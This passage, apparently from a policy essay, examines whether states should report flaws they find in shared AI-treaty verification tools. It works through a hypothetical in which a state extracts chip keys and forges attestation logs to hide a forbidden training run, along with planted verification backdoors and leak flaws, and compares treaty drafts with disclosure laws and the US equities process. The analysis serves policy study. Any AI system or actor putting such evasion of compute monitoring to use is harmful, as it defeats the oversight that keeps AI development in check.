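# Disclosure duties and incentives when a state finds a flaw in shared verification technology

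## Shared verification tools and the choices open to a state that finds a flaw

Shared verification technology is equipment, software or a protocol that two or more states rely on to check that each keeps an agreement. Arms control offers several precedents. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear verification methods, and the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed type and resolution. Researchers now propose something similar for artificial intelligence. If states agreed to limit how they build or deploy the most powerful AI systems, each would want evidence that the others were complying, and much of it would come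 from shared devices and software.

Sooner or later somebody will find a flaw in one of those tools. If a party to the agreement finds it, through its own agencies, laboratories or companies, that party is called the finder state, and it knows something its counterpart does not. It can report the flaw, exploit it at once, or keep it secret for possible later use, which is known as hoarding. Opinions differ on whether a treaty should require the finder state to report, pay it to do so, or leave the choice to the state. Several groups have drafted treaty texts, but no verified AI agreement was in force in December 2026, so nobody has yet seen a state make this choice about an AI verification tool. Most of the evidence comes from analogies with nuclear inspection, computer security and the law on reporting disease outbreaks.

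### What an agreement would check, and with what

The rules could take many forms. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the example of a rule requiring developers to test whether a new model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing the model widely. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss a cap on training runs, the long computations that produce a model. Whatever the rule, the verifier must confirm that a state's chips are doing the work it declares and that no undeclared work is going on elsewhere, whether in a hidden data centre or on chips missing from the accounts. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of advanced AI chips for months.

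Remote attestation is the most important tool for what follows. It lets a chip sign a statement about what software it is running, which others can check from a distance. In a typical design, the manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. When the chip loads a program, it computes a short digital fingerprint of the code. A verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs that number together with the fingerprint, and the verifier checks the signature against the certificate. If the signature is valid and the fingerprint is that of an approved program, the verifier concludes that a genuine chip is running that program at that moment. Scher and Thiergart describe a version that checks location, in which the chip replies to servers around the world and the delay in its replies limits how far away it can be.

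Attestation also supports the trusted execution environment, a part of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner. Two states could use one to test one state's model without revealing its weights, the numbers that make up the model, to the other. The environment would run only code that both states had approved.

The other technical tools check a state's claims from outside the chip:

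- A network tap intercepts the data passing between chips, so that a verifier can compare the traffic with the work the state has declared.
- Recomputation means running a sample of the declared training steps again, in a data centre that both sides trust, to see whether the same results come out.
- A cryptographic proof is a piece of mathematics that lets a verifier confirm that a stated computation produced a stated result, in some versions without seeing the model or the data.

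Recomputation is paired with what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, and the verifier checks entries in it. The state then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. Power meters and other sensors can give an independent estimate of total chip-hours.

Very little of this technology is ready. Secure boot, which stops a chip from loading unapproved software, and confidential computing, the commercial name for trusted execution environments, are already sold in products. But Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing AI chips were secure enough against a well-resourced state, and they judged that most of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research. Their most hopeful estimate was for a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and can inspect its memory. They thought engineers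 could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to chips already in use. Eight months later, Baker and colleagues still listed suitable network taps, tamper-proof enclosures and mutually trusted computing clusters as things somebody had to design, build or identify, along with the software to interpret data from the taps and sensors. Cryptographic proofs have so far required far more computing than the work they cover, so they are hard to apply to a large training run. In November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by a group that includes Chinese and American scholars (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), still described the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing more research and testing.

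Low-tech methods are further along. Inspectors could visit data centres and count chips now, if the host let them in, and whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new equipment. Baker and colleagues treat these human methods as separate layers of verification, so that a state need not rely on chip-based verification alone. They think the technical layers will probably remain possible to circumvent until the research advances. The technical tools would therefore have many flaws in the early years of any agreement.

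### Where diplomacy stands

The two governments whose agreement would matter most, the United States and China, have not begun to negotiate verification. On 24 September 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). They had met once before on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Two days after the announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington had resulted in a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

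Neither comes with any verification or enforcement, as Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* She classes them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other. The expected agenda supports her view. The Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, gave three topics for November: a common definition of major risk, rules for notifying the other side of incidents, and widening the talks to give more countries a voice. Its version of the notification rules would include deadlines and some consequence for a state that fails to notify. That is the closest the talks have come to a duty of disclosure, but it concerns models that escape control, not the tools for checking on them. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but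 Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement named who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate session. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told an audience beforehand that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that the two sides would share methods for testing models. Donald Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The AI result Bessent reported afterwards was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which mentions no separate dialogue. Five days after the meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*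 (2026) still gave November as the date for the next round.

### One flaw, two states

In a hypothetical case, states A and B have agreed that neither will train a model above a certain size without the other's review. Each has declared 10,000 AI chips of the same make. Each chip signs logs of the programs it runs, and these logs go into a monthly account. Over thirty days, each state's chips supply 7.2 million chip-hours, and the state must show that nearly all of them went to permitted work, such as answering customers' questions. A laboratory in A then discovers how to extract the secret key from a chip it has physical access to, as researchers have already done with some commercial processors. Anyone who has a chip's key can sign any log as if it came from that chip.

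A could now put 4,000 of its chips to work on a forbidden training run while signing logs that record them as answering questions. This would hide 2.88 million chip-hours, two-fifths of the month's total, and the reported hours would still add up. Scher and Thiergart identify the same weakness in location checks, where a party that extracts the key can make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

These flaws fall into three types, according to the error they cause. A single flaw can belong to all three, as the one A found does.

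| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | Who gains | What A could do with the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-pass flaw | Forbidden activity looks compliant | The inspected side | Sign innocent logs for its own chips while they train a forbidden model |
| False-alarm flaw | Compliant activity looks like a breach | The accusing side | Obtain the key of one of B's chips and produce a signed log of a training run that B never carried out |
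| Leak flaw | One party learns secrets that the tool should protect | The inspecting side | Pass off an ordinary computer as a trusted execution environment, so that B sends in its model for testing and A copies it |

In a mutual agreement each state inspects the other, so a false-pass flaw that helps A to cheat would also help B to cheat if B found it. The flaw's value to A depends on whether A wants to break the limit more than it fears that B will. A state that intends to comply gains nothing from the flaw and risks being cheated by the other state.

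Once everyone knows that the chips can produce false evidence of a breach, a state that really has breached the treaty can blame the chips. A false-alarm flaw can also put pressure on an innocent state. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate with a check, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does. Under such a rule, if B faced a forged log, it would have to either open more of its data centres to clear its name or refuse and look guilty. Opening them would give A information, and refusing would strengthen A's accusation.

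### Report, use or hoard

A can report the flaw to B directly, to the chip's manufacturer, or to a coordinator, a neutral body that receives reports, checks them and decides who should know and when. Reporting ends A's chance to use the flaw, but it also ends B's. Another drawback for A is that the report reveals how good its laboratories are at breaking into chips, and perhaps which chips they have been trying to break into.

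A can use the flaw now, for the hidden training run, the false accusation or the theft of B's model. Each of these would breach the agreement, or at least its spirit, and risk exposure through another layer of verification. The size of that risk depends on how good the other layers are. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to classify chips' work by power consumption when a capable state is trying to disguise it, so power readings may not catch 4,000 chips that are training a model when they should be answering questions.

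A can also hoard the flaw, continuing to comply but telling no one, so that it can exploit the flaw if the agreement collapses or a crisis makes a secret training run seem worth the danger. A's government may see this as ordinary insurance. A could even use the secret defensively, by searching B's logs for signs of the same forgery and relying more on its own intelligence about B's data centres. But if B learned of the secret, it could not tell whether A was insuring itself or preparing to cheat. Meanwhile, the flaw stays open, so A is betting on a low rediscovery rate, the yearly chance that someone else independently finds a flaw one party already knows.

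### Why this is not an ordinary software bug

Software companies and the researchers who find flaws in their products usually follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the researcher first tells those who can repair the flaw and then, after an agreed time, tells the public. The analogy to a treaty's verification tools fails in several respects.

People who depend on a product usually want its flaws fixed. A bank, for example, wants its software to keep out thieves, who have no part in the contract between the bank and its supplier. Under a verification agreement, the states that rely on the technology are also the ones that might cheat. State A depends on the chips to monitor State B but might also welcome a way around them. Either state may therefore want the flaw to persist.

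The manufacturer that repairs the flaw may be based in a rival state. If a company in B makes the chips and A reports the flaw to it, B's government may well find out. Until the flaw is repaired, B would then have a working method of forgery and 10,000 chips to try it on. If the manufacturer is in A, B must install a repair written by its rival's engineers in the equipment it uses to monitor that rival. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip verification, and add that insecure chips may need to be replaced altogether. A flaw in the silicon may be impossible to patch, in which case the repair could take as long as making and installing new hardware.

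Reporting a flaw also casts doubt on past records. When a company patches an ordinary bug, its customers mostly care about whether they are safe from now on. But if A announces after two years that anyone with the right laboratory could have forged the signatures, all twenty-four monthly accounts from each side come into question. B will wonder whether A used the flaw before reporting it, and A cannot easily prove that it did not. An honest state that reports a flaw therefore brings suspicion on itself that it could have avoided by staying silent.

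How much a report damages confidence in past checks depends on what else the parties were relying on. Baker and colleagues want states to build six largely independent layers, each able in principle to verify compliance alone, so that if one fails, the others still work. If A and B had also kept records of their past workloads, they could rerun a sample to see whether the declared work was real. That would restore only some confidence, because Baker and colleagues list tests that catch code and data designed to fool partial recomputation as an open research problem. Members of a regime that relied on attestation alone would have no other evidence to fall back on, so they would have the strongest reason to fear a report.

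### Found flaws and planted flaws

So far, A has found an accidental flaw. A flaw can also be planted, and is then called a backdoor. In their study of joint research between rivals, Bucknall and colleagues raise the possibility that a state helping to develop a verification mechanism could secretly build in "verification backdoors" and later use them to feign compliance. They expect the difficulty of doing this unnoticed to vary greatly between mechanisms.

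Unlike a state that finds an accidental flaw, a state that plants a backdoor has decided to exploit it before the tool is in use, and it is very unlikely to report it. It can also make the backdoor hard for others to use, for instance by tying it to a secret that only it holds, so it has less to fear from rediscovery than a state that finds a flaw and keeps it secret. A duty to report discoveries would therefore do little to restrain it. A treaty would need a separate ban on planting flaws and some way to catch violators.

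Outsiders, however, may be unable to tell a well-made backdoor from a programmer's error. If B's experts find a weakness in a component that A's engineers wrote, B's report will sound like an accusation even when the weakness was an honest mistake, and A will deny planting it whether it did or not. B therefore has a reason to hesitate before reporting, and A has a reason to treat the report as propaganda.

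Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out cooperation between rivals. They judged research on verification mechanisms less challenging than work on shared infrastructure or evaluations, based on how far cooperation in each area would advance AI capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival openings for harm. They also think joint development could increase mutual trust in the resulting tools. To guard against backdoors, they propose developing the whole system in the open, with published code and large bug bounties, which are payments to anyone who finds a flaw. This suits software, which anyone can read and compile, but works less well for chips, because a published design does not prove that the factory followed it. Until someone can check whether a scan of a finished chip matches its published description, which Baker and colleagues list as another unsolved problem, open development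 will protect a chip's design better than the chip itself.

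## The case for a binding duty to report

Inviting outsiders to hunt for flaws does not make a state disclose a flaw it has already found and kept secret. The most direct remedy is a treaty clause requiring each party to report, within a fixed time, any flaw it finds in a shared verification tool. The arguments for such a clause draw on the structure of the bargain and on analogies with other fields.

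A flaw in a shared tool exposes every party, since B could use the key-extraction method as easily as A. Both states would be safer if the manufacturer repaired the chips, but each would prefer to be the only one with the method, and neither wants to give up a secret while the other keeps one. Under a mutual duty to report, A discloses the flaws it finds in return for B's promise to do the same.

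Silence also undermines the bargain. If A knows how to forge its logs and keeps quiet, B goes on limiting its own AI work in return for evidence that A knows may be worthless. Inspectors would also visit data centres more often if they knew the signed logs were unreliable.

The strongest argument for the duty is that it makes violations easier to prove. Suppose a defector brings B a file showing that A's laboratory learned to extract keys two years ago. Without a duty to report, the file doesn't prove that A did anything unlawful. A can say it kept the secret as insurance, and B would have to show that A used it, which is very hard when the forged logs look innocent. With a duty, B needs to show only that A knew of the flaw and let the reporting deadline pass, which is itself a breach. The duty also makes an honest report look more routine, because every party has promised to make one, although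 that depends on how other states respond in practice.

### What the draft agreements require

The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has fifteen articles, none of which obliges a party to report a flaw in a verification tool. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps in training. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring of AI chips in declared data centres. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It,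 Everyone Dies*, also contains no duty to report flaws.

In their notes on chip monitoring, Scher and colleagues warn that current technology probably has vulnerabilities that would let chip owners get round remote checks. They propose keeping inspectors on site, or the chips switched off, until the technology matures.

Several of the agreement's clauses come close to a duty to disclose a flaw. Article IV obliges a party that discovers a training run above the limit to report it and stop it, but this covers only the forbidden run, not a flaw that might hide one. Article XI lets a party raise a concern with another, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and clarify within five days. B could use this to ask A whether it knew of a flaw, but only if B already suspected something.

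Articles VIII and IX come closest to a duty to report flaws. Article VIII restricts research that would "undermine verification of compliance", and Article IX has each state set up a secure channel for reporting inadvertent discoveries of restricted research to the technical body. A laboratory that found the key-extraction method by accident might fall under this, although the article's examples concern training methods and chip design or manufacture. A laboratory that set out to break the chip would not have made an inadvertent discovery. The technical body could also classify such work as banned research, which parties may not fund, publish or share, so a security team that tested the chips in good faith could be in breach before it found anything. The version that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published in 2026 under the same title keeps the aim of stopping research that endangers verifiability.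 A duty to report flaws would therefore need an explicit permission to look for them.

Adding the duty to this draft without other changes would put a state that obeyed it at a disadvantage. Under Article X, the technical body passes everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If those two are A and B, a flaw that A reported would reach B before anyone had repaired it. Under Article VII, the chips must be shut down if the technical body decides its verification methods no longer give enough assurance, so A's report could shut down A's own 10,000 chips. The technical body's director can change some rules, such as the training limits, immediately for thirty days, but cannot change verification methods this way, and either country could veto a replacement method.

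The wider literature has not addressed this question either. The survey *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement and what should happen when someone detects a violation.

### Precedents in international law

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers, the *Saumarez* and the *Volage*, struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and lives were lost. The International Court of Justice (1949) could not establish who had laid the mines, and found too little proof that Albania had colluded with Yugoslavia to lay them. It still held Albania responsible, because Albania had known about the minefield and warned nobody.

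The Court found that Albania had a duty to notify shipping in general of the minefield and a duty to warn the approaching warships. It based both on general principles, including "elementary considerations of humanity" and each state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory against the rights of other states. The time available determined how much Albania had to do. If the mines had been laid only the night before, a notice to all shipping might have been impossible. But Albania still had time to warn the warships, because a lookout post reported them at about 13:00, almost two hours before the first explosion.

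The judgment also shows how to prove what a state knew. The Court held that control over territory does not by itself show knowledge, but that a victim unable to get direct evidence from inside another state may rely on inferences that leave no reasonable doubt. The Court pointed to Albania's close watch on the channel and to its protest telegrams, which complained about British ships but did not mention the mines. Experts also sent a blacked-out boat past the coast on a moonless night, and observers at a lookout post saw and heard it.

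The Corfu Channel case is the nearest precedent for punishing a state's silence without proof that it exploited what it knew, but the analogy is loose. The mines lay in Albania's own waters and threatened sailors' lives, whereas a chip flaw threatens the reliability of evidence and sits in equipment all over the world. No court has extended the principle that far, so the treaty would have to establish the duty itself.

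States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and it took effect a month later. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. It creates a written duty to report any accident that releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and that could matter for the radiological safety of another state. The state concerned must "forthwith notify" the states that are or may be physically affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), though the convention sets no deadline in hours. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists the facilities and activities covered, from any reactor "wherever located" to radioisotope power sources in spacecraft.

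The International Health Regulations of 2005, which bind almost every country, set a deadline for reporting. Under Article 6, a state must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing any event on its territory that may constitute a public health emergency of international concern. Officials assess whether the event's impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel and trade. The state must notify if the answer to any two of these questions is yes, and it must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox. Another article sets the same 24-hour limit for reporting evidence of risks outside the state's territory. This duty is closer to the case of a verification flaw, which A may find in its own laboratory but which exists equally in B's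 data centres.

Only one of the international precedents covers software flaws, and it is not binding. In 2015 a United Nations group of governmental experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms for states' conduct in cyberspace. Under norm (j), states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities in information and communications technology and share information on available remedies. The General Assembly then called on members to be guided by the experts' report. The norm has no deadline or penalty, and a government can encourage reporting while keeping secret the flaws its own agencies find.

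### Two domestic reporting laws

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of hardware and software that connect to a network to report flaws that are being actively exploited. *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026, more than a year before the Act's other product requirements. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, counts a flaw as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The manufacturer sends all of these to both ENISA and a national response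 team, which normally passes them on to its counterparts in other member states but may delay doing so on security grounds.

China's rules reach further in one respect, because they also cover flaws that nobody has exploited. The Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products, in force since 1 September 2021, give a product's provider two days to report a flaw to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The platform shares reports with a notification centre under the public security authorities and with the national computer emergency team. Independent researchers face no such deadline, although the regulations encourage them to report. Researchers may not publish details before the provider has a remedy, unless they first agree this with the provider and tell the authorities. They also may not share details of undisclosed flaws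 with foreign organisations or individuals other than the provider.

This last rule could conflict with a treaty duty. Suppose B is China, and a private Chinese laboratory finds the key-extraction flaw in a chip that an American company makes. The regulations allow the laboratory to tell the company but not A's government, and an international technical body would presumably count as a foreign organisation too. A researcher who reported directly to the treaty body would then break Chinese law. China could avoid the conflict by having its government make the report, but its agencies would then see every such flaw first and decide when to pass it on. It could also write an exemption into the regulations for listed verification tools. Without either step, China would be in breach of the treaty, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a state cannot excuse a breach by citing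 its domestic law.

The conflict is reversed when the chip's maker is Chinese. If state A tells the maker about the flaw, the maker must tell its government within two days, so A is in effect reporting to state B, whether it means to or not.

American and European law could also cause problems. Scher and colleagues note that under US export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign person can require a licence. They mean this as a way to contain AI research, but the same rules could delay an American contractor who wanted to describe a chip flaw to a Chinese inspector. Once somebody exploits a flaw, the EU law requires the manufacturer to tell European authorities that may have no part in the treaty, so news of the flaw could spread before a repair exists. In its client note *Get Ready* (2026), the law firm Skadden expects the new duty to increase pressure on companies to disclose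 flaws to other governments too.

### What a reporting clause must define

None of these rules would transfer directly to a verification agreement, so the table applies each by analogy to the flaw that A has found but not yet used.

| Rule | When the report is due | Would A's unused flaw trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corfu Channel judgment | As soon as a warning is possible | Perhaps: the duty arose before any ship hit a mine, but it concerned danger in Albania's own waters |
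| Nuclear accident convention | "Forthwith" | No, because there has been no accident |
| International Health Regulations | 24 hours after assessment | Perhaps, if a flaw counts as a risk and not only as an event |
| UN norm | No deadline | Yes, but a state may ignore it |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours after awareness | No, until a malicious actor exploits it |
| China's 2021 regulations | Two days | Yes, if the product's provider learns of it |

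A treaty would need a reporting duty that is triggered as early as China's and binds governments as well as companies. Its drafters would still have to settle several definitions.

The clause would work better if it defined a flaw by its effect, as any method that produces a false pass, a false alarm or a leak in a listed tool. A clause that covered only programming errors would miss ways of fooling a sound device, such as making a training run's power use look like ordinary work. Negotiators may want to exclude trivial flaws, but the cut-off would have to be low. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, which is about 280,000 chip-hours. If A's chips perform like H100s, this is under 4 per cent of the 7.2 million chip-hours in its monthly account, so a flaw that worked on one chip in twenty-five would be enough to hide a forbidden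 run within a month.

An intelligence agency may know of a flaw while the ministry that handles the treaty does not. The law of state responsibility treats the conduct of any state organ as the conduct of the state, and a reporting clause could treat knowledge the same way. The clause should probably not require states to search for flaws. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does not require manufacturers to search their old products, and, as Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* puts it, "the boundary is knowledge rather than existence". A state could avoid such a duty by not following up a lead, but requiring parties to investigate credible reports would reduce that temptation.

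A binding duty to report would have to cover flaws found by contractors, or a government could leave its best finds with the companies it pays. The nuclear accident convention already covers the activities of persons and companies under a state's jurisdiction or control. A verification clause could most simply divide finds by who paid for the work. A find by a contractor hired to examine the tool would count as the state's own from the day it was made. Each state would pass a law requiring independent companies and universities to report their finds to it, and the state's own deadline would run from the day it received their report. The duty would also cover flaws that a government bought from a broker or stole from a rival.

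A duty to report needs a rule for when the deadline starts to run. Starting at the first suspicion would fill the system with false leads, while starting at a completed assessment would reward states for assessing slowly. The health regulations limit that delay by requiring national authorities to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. A verification clause could similarly pair a reporting deadline with an assessment deadline, perhaps with longer limits, since confirming an attack on a chip can take weeks of laboratory work. The clause would also need to cover flaws found before it took effect. According to ENISA, the EU duty does not extend to flaws whose exploitation the manufacturer already knew about before the rules applied. In a verification treaty, the same exemption would let each side keep secret the flaws it already knew about, so the parties would have to declare them on the day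 the treaty took effect.

ENISA's reporting form suggests how a finder state could stage its report. The 24-hour warning has to name little more than the manufacturer and the product, the 72-hour notification adds the general nature of the flaw and any measures taken, and a full description is due only in the final report. A staged report from A would warn B to stop relying on the logs without yet showing B how to forge them. A treaty should also require the date of the discovery and a statement of whether A had ever used the flaw, neither of which a manufacturer has to supply. A could lie about both, but the lie would be a further breach for B to prove if the truth came out. A should be able to leave out how its laboratory found the flaw, unless the repair depends on it.

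### Whether a duty binds only the honest

One objection is that a state planning to cheat will ignore the clause. An honest state A would then give up its insurance while a dishonest state B kept its own, which could leave A worse off than if neither had promised to report flaws.

One reply from defenders of a duty to report is that if B has been hoarding the key-extraction method and A independently finds and reports it, the repair stops B from using it too. This helps only where the two states find the same flaws and someone can fix them.

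Hoarding a flaw also requires the cooperation of people, including the engineers who found it and the officials who approved keeping it secret. The MIRI draft protects whistleblowers who give credible information about violations and obliges states to offer them asylum. Without a duty to report, keeping a flaw secret is not a violation, so an engineer who exposed it could probably not rely on that protection. Adding the duty would protect her. It would also help officials who want the flaw repaired, since they could tell colleagues who disagree that keeping it secret is illegal. Many governments are divided in this way, and a legal rule can lead them to choose repair when they otherwise might not.

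Finally, a state that breaches the duty can be penalized without proof that anyone trained a forbidden model. In the MIRI draft, the penalties include extra monitoring, surrender of AI hardware and a call for sanctions. But an executive council decides on them by consensus, and its founding members are the United States and China. Either country could therefore block a finding against itself, leaving the other to respond alone or withdraw. The annotated treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website has a fifteen-member council that decides most questions by majority. This would give a duty to report more force against the great powers, but it also gives them a reason to refuse the arrangement.

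## The case for leaving the decision to the state that finds the flaw

Neither the United States nor Britain accepts a binding duty to report the flaws that its own agencies find in commercial software. Officials decide case by case whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret, through an internal procedure called an equities process. Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, defended this approach in a November 2017 statement reprinted by Sauter (2017) in *Document*. Disclosing every flaw immediately, he wrote, would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", because rival states and criminals would go on collecting flaws. No government appears to have published a policy on flaws in treaty-verification tools, so the argument for discretion there rests largely on an analogy with software.

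### What a state would lose by reporting

Intelligence agencies value software flaws because they give access to other people's computers. Under a verification agreement, the most useful thing to learn that way would be whether the other side is cheating. Suppose A finds a leak flaw in the network taps at B's data centres. The treaty gives A's inspectors only a summary of the traffic between chips, but the flaw lets A read the traffic itself. A can then see whether B is training a model on chips that it lists as answering customers' questions. If A reports the flaw, the manufacturer repairs the taps and A must again rely on evidence that B may have learned to fake. A defender of discretion could say that the secret helps the agreement survive, because A can check a suspicion instead of leaving the agreement over it.

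Arms control gives this some support. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 let each side check the other by "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and forbade interference with them. But both governments knew about the satellites and had accepted them in writing, and the satellites did not depend on a defect in equipment both had agreed to trust. B has not agreed to let A exploit the flaw, which would expose B's trade secrets as well as a forbidden training run.

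A report can also reveal the finder's methods and sources. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes an insider's claim that the government had already "given up some really exquisite capabilities" by disclosing flaws. If A's laboratory uses a new laser technique to read a key out of a chip, a report could alert B to the technique and lead B to protect its military hardware against it. If A instead learned of the flaw from a spy in B's chip-breaking programme, a report might deprive A of the only source who could say whether B was exploiting the flaw.

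Joyce's point about disarmament is stronger where nobody can enforce the duty to disclose. A state with an independent press, courts and a legislature that audits its spies would struggle to break a reporting clause for long, while a closed state might do so for years. If nobody can repair the chips, B might also learn from A's report how to exploit the flaw. A fixed rule would still require A to report, whereas officials with discretion could wait until replacement chips were ready and meanwhile ask for more inspections without giving the reason.

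### How the American process works

The United States set up its Vulnerabilities Equities Process in 2010 and kept it secret until 2014, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. In 2014 researchers discovered Heartbleed, a flaw in software that encrypts web traffic. Bloomberg reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, had known about it for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied this and revealed the process as evidence that the government leaned towards disclosure. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the White House published a revised charter in November 2017, after the government lost control of hacking tools that others then used in large attacks.

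Ten departments and agencies sit on the Equities Review Board: the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and the Treasury, the budget office, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA takes part through the Department of Defense and also acts as the secretariat. The board meets monthly, or sooner if a case is urgent. A flaw that the software's maker does not know about goes through these steps:

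1. The agency that found it sends the secretariat a description and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. Any agency with an interest has five business days to agree or object.
3. If agencies disagree, they have seven business days to seek a consensus. If that fails, the board votes, and an agency on the losing side can contest the result.
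4. If the decision is to disclose, the finding agency tells the maker, preferably within seven business days. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board looks at it again every year, or within one business day of learning that somebody else is exploiting it.

The board can also choose something in between, such as telling only selected organisations, limiting how agencies use the flaw, or informing the maker by "indirect means".

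The charter sorts the board's questions into four groups. The defensive questions cover how widely people use and rely on the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do with it, and whether the maker would repair it and users would install the repair. The operational questions cover the flaw's value for intelligence, police work and military operations, whether other methods would serve as well, and whether disclosure would reveal sources or methods. The other two groups cover the damage to relations with industry and with other countries if it came out that the government knew of the flaw. The default is to disclose unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

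According to Zero Day's article, agencies need not submit a flaw to the board if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or if a foreign government shared it under a memorandum of understanding. They only have to tell the board's chair that they have it.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* contains the first published count. The government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were reconsiderations from earlier years, so the board had previously chosen to keep those ten secret. The appendix does not give the number it kept secret in 2023. The law, in the text on GovInfo, also requires a count of disclosed flaws that are known to have been patched, but the intelligence agencies do not collect that figure.

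Officials have said that the government discloses more than 90 per cent of the flaws that go through review. If that held in 2023, the board kept no more than about four. But the percentage leaves out flaws that never reach the board, and it gives a minor bug the same weight as a way into most of the world's computers. The default of disclosing flaws is also easy to change, because Congress has put only the reporting requirements into law. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, told Zero Day that a new administration could easily switch to keeping flaws unless there was a reason to disclose them. In *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, Willcockson (2021) proposed writing the process into law, with disclosure as the default.

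### The British version

The process that GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, published in 2018 also starts from a presumption of disclosure. A panel of technical experts examines each flaw, and a board of senior officials takes the cases the panel cannot settle. The panel includes staff from the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm, whose chief executive chairs a committee that oversees the process. At least once a year, officials review any decision to keep a flaw secret. Flaws in products that the maker no longer supports are exempt, since telling the maker would not lead to a repair. If a treaty copied this exemption, a flaw in an unpatchable chip might fall outside the process.

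The main difference is who checks the officials' work. In the United States, the intelligence committees of Congress receive annual figures, but an aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zero Day that these do not allow proper oversight. Since 2022, Britain has given the job to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who can inspect how GCHQ runs the process. Neither country includes outsiders who depend on the product in the decision, and neither publishes how many flaws it keeps secret.

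### EternalBlue

The main evidence against keeping flaws secret is EternalBlue, a hacking tool that exploited a flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files and printers over a network. It let an attacker take control of a computer remotely without a password. Former officials told the Washington Post in May 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years and collected an extraordinary amount of intelligence with it. They also said officials had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to tell Microsoft about. The NSA has never publicly confirmed this account.

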